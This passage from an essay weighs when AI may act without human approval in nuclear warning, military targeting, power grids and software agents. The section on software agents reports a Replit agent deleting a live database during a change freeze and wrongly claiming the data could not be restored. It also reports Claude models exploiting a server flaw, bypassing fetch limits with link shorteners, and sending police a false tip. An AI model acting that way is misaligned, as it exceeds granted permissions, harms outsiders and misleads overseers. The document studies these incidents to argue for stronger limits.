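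False alarms can at least occur in peacetime, but showing that they are rare enough would take too long to be practical. If a system checked its sensors once a minute and wrongly launched in one check in a billion, it would start an accidental war about once every 1,900 years. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, testers would have to run the system for around 5,700 years without a false alarm and without updating it.

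Real attacks are so rare that an alarm from even a good warning system is weak evidence of one. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and the system gives one false alarm a century, there will be ten false alarms for each real one. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data and found no missiles. Like Petrov four years later, they had a source of information besides the conclusion on the screen.

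Lowther and McGiffin's best argument is that if missiles from a submarine can arrive in perhaps ten minutes, a president may be dead before anyone has explained the options. But a country that keeps its own missile submarines hidden at sea doesn't have to answer that quickly, because those submarines can still respond days later. Britain prepares for the death of its leaders by having each prime minister handwrite letters that stay sealed on the submarines. The prime minister makes the judgment in advance, as Santoro recommends, but people still open the letter and carry out what it says.

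The written commitments cover little. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, the White House reported that both had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Keating describes this as a joint statement that AI systems shouldn't have the authority to launch. The statement covers the decision but not the warning on which a leader would base it. It sets no minimum time for deciding and gives neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

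People should keep control of launch decisions. AI could still help with warning if officers keep direct access to the sensor data and the AI's estimate supplements the existing checks. Letting AI filter out alarms is different, because it would then be deciding which alarms officers see. The Chinese ship incident also suggests that a machine's mistake can go unnoticed when it is formatted as an ordinary report.

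### AI that selects people to attack

Armies already let AI suggest targets. A further step would be to let the system attack the people it picks. Santoro's argument about the white van, in which engineers build a soldier's cues into a model, supports something like this. Supporters expect fewer mistakes and faster attacks.

Lavender, the Israeli system used in Gaza, is the main example of AI selecting people by name. Most public information about it comes from an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000. The reported error rate of about 10% came from an army check of a few hundred names. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

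If 10% of the whole list was wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Gaza had about two million residents who belonged to no armed group, so Lavender could have classified 99.8% of them correctly and still marked those 3,700. Keating connects the errors with the high number of civilian deaths, but the death toll can't be calculated from the number of errors, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and many civilians died in strikes on people whom Lavender had marked correctly.

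The 10% error rate is also weak evidence. Measuring it requires finding out who really belonged to an armed group, and the checkers may have used much the same intelligence as the system. A company that deletes the wrong storage volume can find out when a colleague complains. After a strike, the people who could have reported the mistake may be dead, so an army can kill the wrong man and record the strike as a success.

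It is often impossible to see whether someone is a fighter. A missile's speed and course are strong evidence of what it is, but a militant on his way home looks like anyone else. In an open environment, the remaining evidence is phone records and acquaintances, which militants have in common with families, neighbours and aid workers.

Holding fire is usually less final here than in missile defence. If the army leaves a man alone tonight, it can probably watch, capture or attack him later, so waiting preserves most of the gain and may bring information. The exception is a man who is about to attack, and in that case a soldier can learn more from the man's actions than from a score.

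### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The intended target was a military facility rather than a list of named people, but people who choose a building because they expect soldiers inside are also choosing whom to kill. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

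The mission considered the strike an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, takes this to mean that the United States committed war crimes, but thinks the mission could have argued it more convincingly. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, more cautiously reports that the United States may have committed them.

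Outdated data is the best-supported of the possible causes. By 11 March, American investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used old targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). According to Bloomberg's later account of the inquiry, summarised in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed it as part of the compound. Satellite pictures had for years shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings.

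Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main database used for targeting. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The planning software itself displayed alerts about this. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports, also from unnamed sources, that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Comparing old and new satellite pictures would have given them reason to doubt it, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

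AI's role is still unresolved. The Pentagon's targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, lets staff plan strikes in one program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was speaking as an outsider. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models were to blame. The paper also said that Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

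The Pentagon could clear up much of this. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school's site. In late October, EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished.

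If Maven did recommend the site, it was working from a record that listed it as a "Revolutionary Guard facility". A perfect recommender would have done the same with that record, and so would a careful officer who read nothing else. Keating reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day. The speed mattered because when software can plan that many strikes, checking them becomes the slow part.

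But the sites could have been checked. If a fresh look at each takes half an hour, 1,000 sites need 500 hours of work, which fifty analysts could finish in ten hours. Most of the sites could have been examined before the war began. The time ratio was well above one for a building that had stood for years, and the plan caused the shortage.

AI may be more useful for finding doubtful targets than for approving them. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. Suppose ten of 1,000 records are outdated, and a checker flags eight of these along with 5% of the sound ones. Analysts would have about 58 sites to recheck, or 29 hours of work, and could stop eight wrong strikes.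 But they might then stop checking the other 942, two of which are outdated.

If an AI selects people as targets, a human who has the evidence and enough time to reject it should therefore have to approve each attack. Approval after 20 seconds doesn't meet that condition. Anyone who accepts the argument from dignity would find even careful approval insufficient if a machine picked the person.

### Power networks: advising and controlling

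*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a 2025 review by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, proposes that AI suggest actions to power grid operators but not carry them out. When a line carries too much power, engineers today think of a remedy from experience and test it in a simulation. They can connect the lines differently, shift generation, limit consumption or use batteries. An AI assistant would search many more combinations of these remedies, recommend some, and learn from the operators' reactions.

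The same review allows more autonomy for railways, where one option is a system that reschedules trains by itself while supervisors adjust its settings. Treating railways differently from the grid is sensible if separate signalling keeps trains apart and the worst likely result of poor rescheduling is a delay, since a poor decision about the grid can black out a region.

Operators can calculate the last moment to decide on an action by subtracting the time the action needs to take effect from the deadline. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect automatically in 15 minutes, and shifting generation takes 6 minutes to work. The operator then has 9 minutes to decide. If review takes 5 minutes, the time ratio is 1.8, so a person can approve the action. If three lines overload at once and each needs its own review, the ratio drops to 0.6. Using a battery that responds in one minute, instead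 of shifting generation, raises it to about 0.9.

An assistant can shorten the review by doing the searching, and this time the gain is real as long as the operator still runs the simulation. But if the operator accepts whatever comes first on the list, the AI controls the grid without anyone having decided that it should.

Published trials show some promise, but mostly in simulation. RTE, the French grid operator, has run competitions in which AI agents managed a simulated network while lines failed, and even the winning agents didn't keep it running in every scenario. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao et al., 2020) describes a prototype in a control centre in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. It read the state of the grid every five minutes and worked out, in less than a second, how to correct voltages and reduce losses.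 The tests used real snapshots of the grid, which can show whether a proposed action would help at that moment, but not how months of such actions would affect a changing network.

Mussi and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, struggles with large networks, and that real examples of people and AI learning from each other remain limited.

AI could be given direct control of some actions before all this is solved, because the actions differ so much. A small voltage change can be reversed within minutes, and clear measurements would justify it. Cutting off customers can kill a patient on a ventilator, as in the case of the hospital whose emergency generator failed. An AI system could make small voltage and battery adjustments within fixed bands if each one is simulated first and the relays are left untouched as a separate safeguard.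 Large disconnections would need approval. When they must happen too fast for approval, devices that follow written rules already perform them, and replacing these devices with a learned system has no obvious benefit.

Two weaknesses remain even with these bands. First, simulations of single failures miss the combinations that led to the large blackouts, and real cascades are too rare to supply many tests. Second, if neighbouring operators buy the same model, they may make the same mistake at the same time. The grid operator can take responsibility for its own system, but somebody with authority over all the operators should decide how many of them may use one model.

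### Software agents that delete, pay or publish

Software companies already sell agents that can do all three, and users can switch approval off. The proposal is to make it normal for agents to take important actions without approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is one attempt to do this for purchases. The user signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent may then buy within those limits without asking.

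Agents have already taken such actions wrongly. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

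Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a wider set of events on real websites and servers. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic informed each agency and the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

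One of these actions was a false tip about a murder. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and performed them. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a message through the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which reported a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general.

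The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, and that they called the delay unacceptable. Fortune also mentions that Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

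In the Philadelphia test, the list of forbidden actions was too short, and elsewhere an agent kept going after it was told to stop. A list of permitted actions, enforced by a separate program, would deal with both problems. In Philadelphia, it might have let the agent read pages and fill in forms but not send them.

In Anthropic's field data, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 out of almost a million. Around 80% of all actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. If people were involved in irreversible actions at the same rate, about 2,200 of the 8,000 had no person involved.

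Human involvement also fell as the work got harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Nearly half the sample was software engineering, where saved versions make many mistakes easy to undo. An agent that mainly writes to customers would take a much higher share of irreversible actions, since Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of one.

Deleting, paying and publishing need different limits. Deletion is the easiest to make safe because the company can keep a copy, but it must keep the copy for longer than it takes to find mistakes. If the copy expires after 30 days and an error is found after 81, as with the Philadelphia tip, the deletion is already permanent.

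A payment can be hard to recover, but a spending cap limits the loss. If an agent may spend $100 a day and an employee checks the account every three days, the agent can lose at most about $300 before someone notices. The cap has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, because fifty copies with separate $100 caps could lose $15,000 in the same three days.

Publishing has no safeguard equivalent to the copy or the cap. One message can reveal a medical record, and readers may save or forward it within seconds. A company can let AI send routine messages with fixed wording to known recipients, but a person should approve anything else first. Blog posts and letters can usually wait for that approval.

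An attacker's instructions are a problem for all three, so a buyer should test the limits by having people try to get around them. The company that runs the agent should answer for the results, including those that affect outsiders such as the Philadelphia police, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

### The five proposals side by side

| Check | Counter-drone defence | Nuclear launch | Selecting people | Power networks | Software agents |
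|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of errors | Mostly equipment, but lives if it hits a crewed aircraft | No upper limit on a false launch | Deaths from a false action; a missed one can often wait | Small for voltage changes, large for cutting off customers | Small with copies and caps, unlimited for published secrets |
| Environment closure | Fairly closed inside a restricted zone | Open, because it depends on an adversary | Open | Closed for one device, open for the whole grid | Open unless sources and actions are restricted |
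| Target clarity | Good for size and speed, poor for intent | Unknown for real attacks | Poor, since a fighter may look like anyone else | Clear measurements, less clear remedies | Depends on how exactly the user states the task |
| Time and the human alternative | Too short only in a mass attack | Long enough if some weapons survive | Usually ample | Minutes for an overload | Usually hours |
| Limits on damage | Zone, cap on shots, block on large objects | None after launch | Weak when lists are long | Fixed bands and separate relays | Copies, caps, permitted actions |
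| Evidence | Obtainable at many sites | Unobtainable | Weak, because errors stay hidden | Simulations and few field trials | Obtainable for one task at a time |
| Authority | Base commander | National leader, with thin agreements between states | Disputed in principle | Grid operator, with a gap between operators | The company that runs the agent |
| Verdict | Delegate within limits | Keep human approval | Keep human approval | Delegate within limits | Delegate within limits, with approval for most publishing |

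No column qualifies for plain delegation as a whole. Parts of the last two come close, such as adjusting a voltage within its band or deleting a file that has a lasting copy. Requiring a person to approve each of these actions would add little except delay.

### Which verdicts better models would change

Better models would allow wider limits for drones, power networks and software agents. Suppose a company lets an agent make 20 deletions a day and one in 200 is wrong, or one mistake every ten days on average. If the company has evidence that a new version gets only one in 10,000 wrong, it could allow 1,000 deletions a day and still expect one mistake every ten days. But a shared fault or a successful attack could then destroy 1,000 files in a day instead of 20, so the cap shouldn't rise as fast as the error rate falls.

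Better models might eventually justify delegating larger actions on power networks, such as shifting generation between plants. That would require field trials as well as good results in simulation, and it would still leave open what happens when every operator uses the same model. For drones, a better recogniser could distinguish a delivery drone from an armed one, so the base could avoid many needless shots. The system would still need to block fire at crewed aircraft, because that protection should work even when the recogniser fails.

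The verdict on letting AI select people as targets is harder to change. A model that detected the playground in Minab would have been valuable, and armies have good reason to want one to check targets. But a list of fixed targets leaves time for human approval, however good the model is. Greater accuracy wouldn't answer the objection of someone who accepts the dignity argument, but someone who rejects that argument could change their mind if machines demonstrably killed fewer civilians than people do, counting the extra strikes that machines make possible. To demonstrate this, armies would have to investigate whom they had killed and publish the results, which depends more on will than on technology.

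A better model would not make it acceptable to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. It can't supply a record of real attacks or limit the harm from launching on a false alarm, and a country with submarines at sea doesn't need its speed. It could improve the warnings officers receive, for instance by recognising sunlight on clouds, but they would still want a second source before believing a warning.
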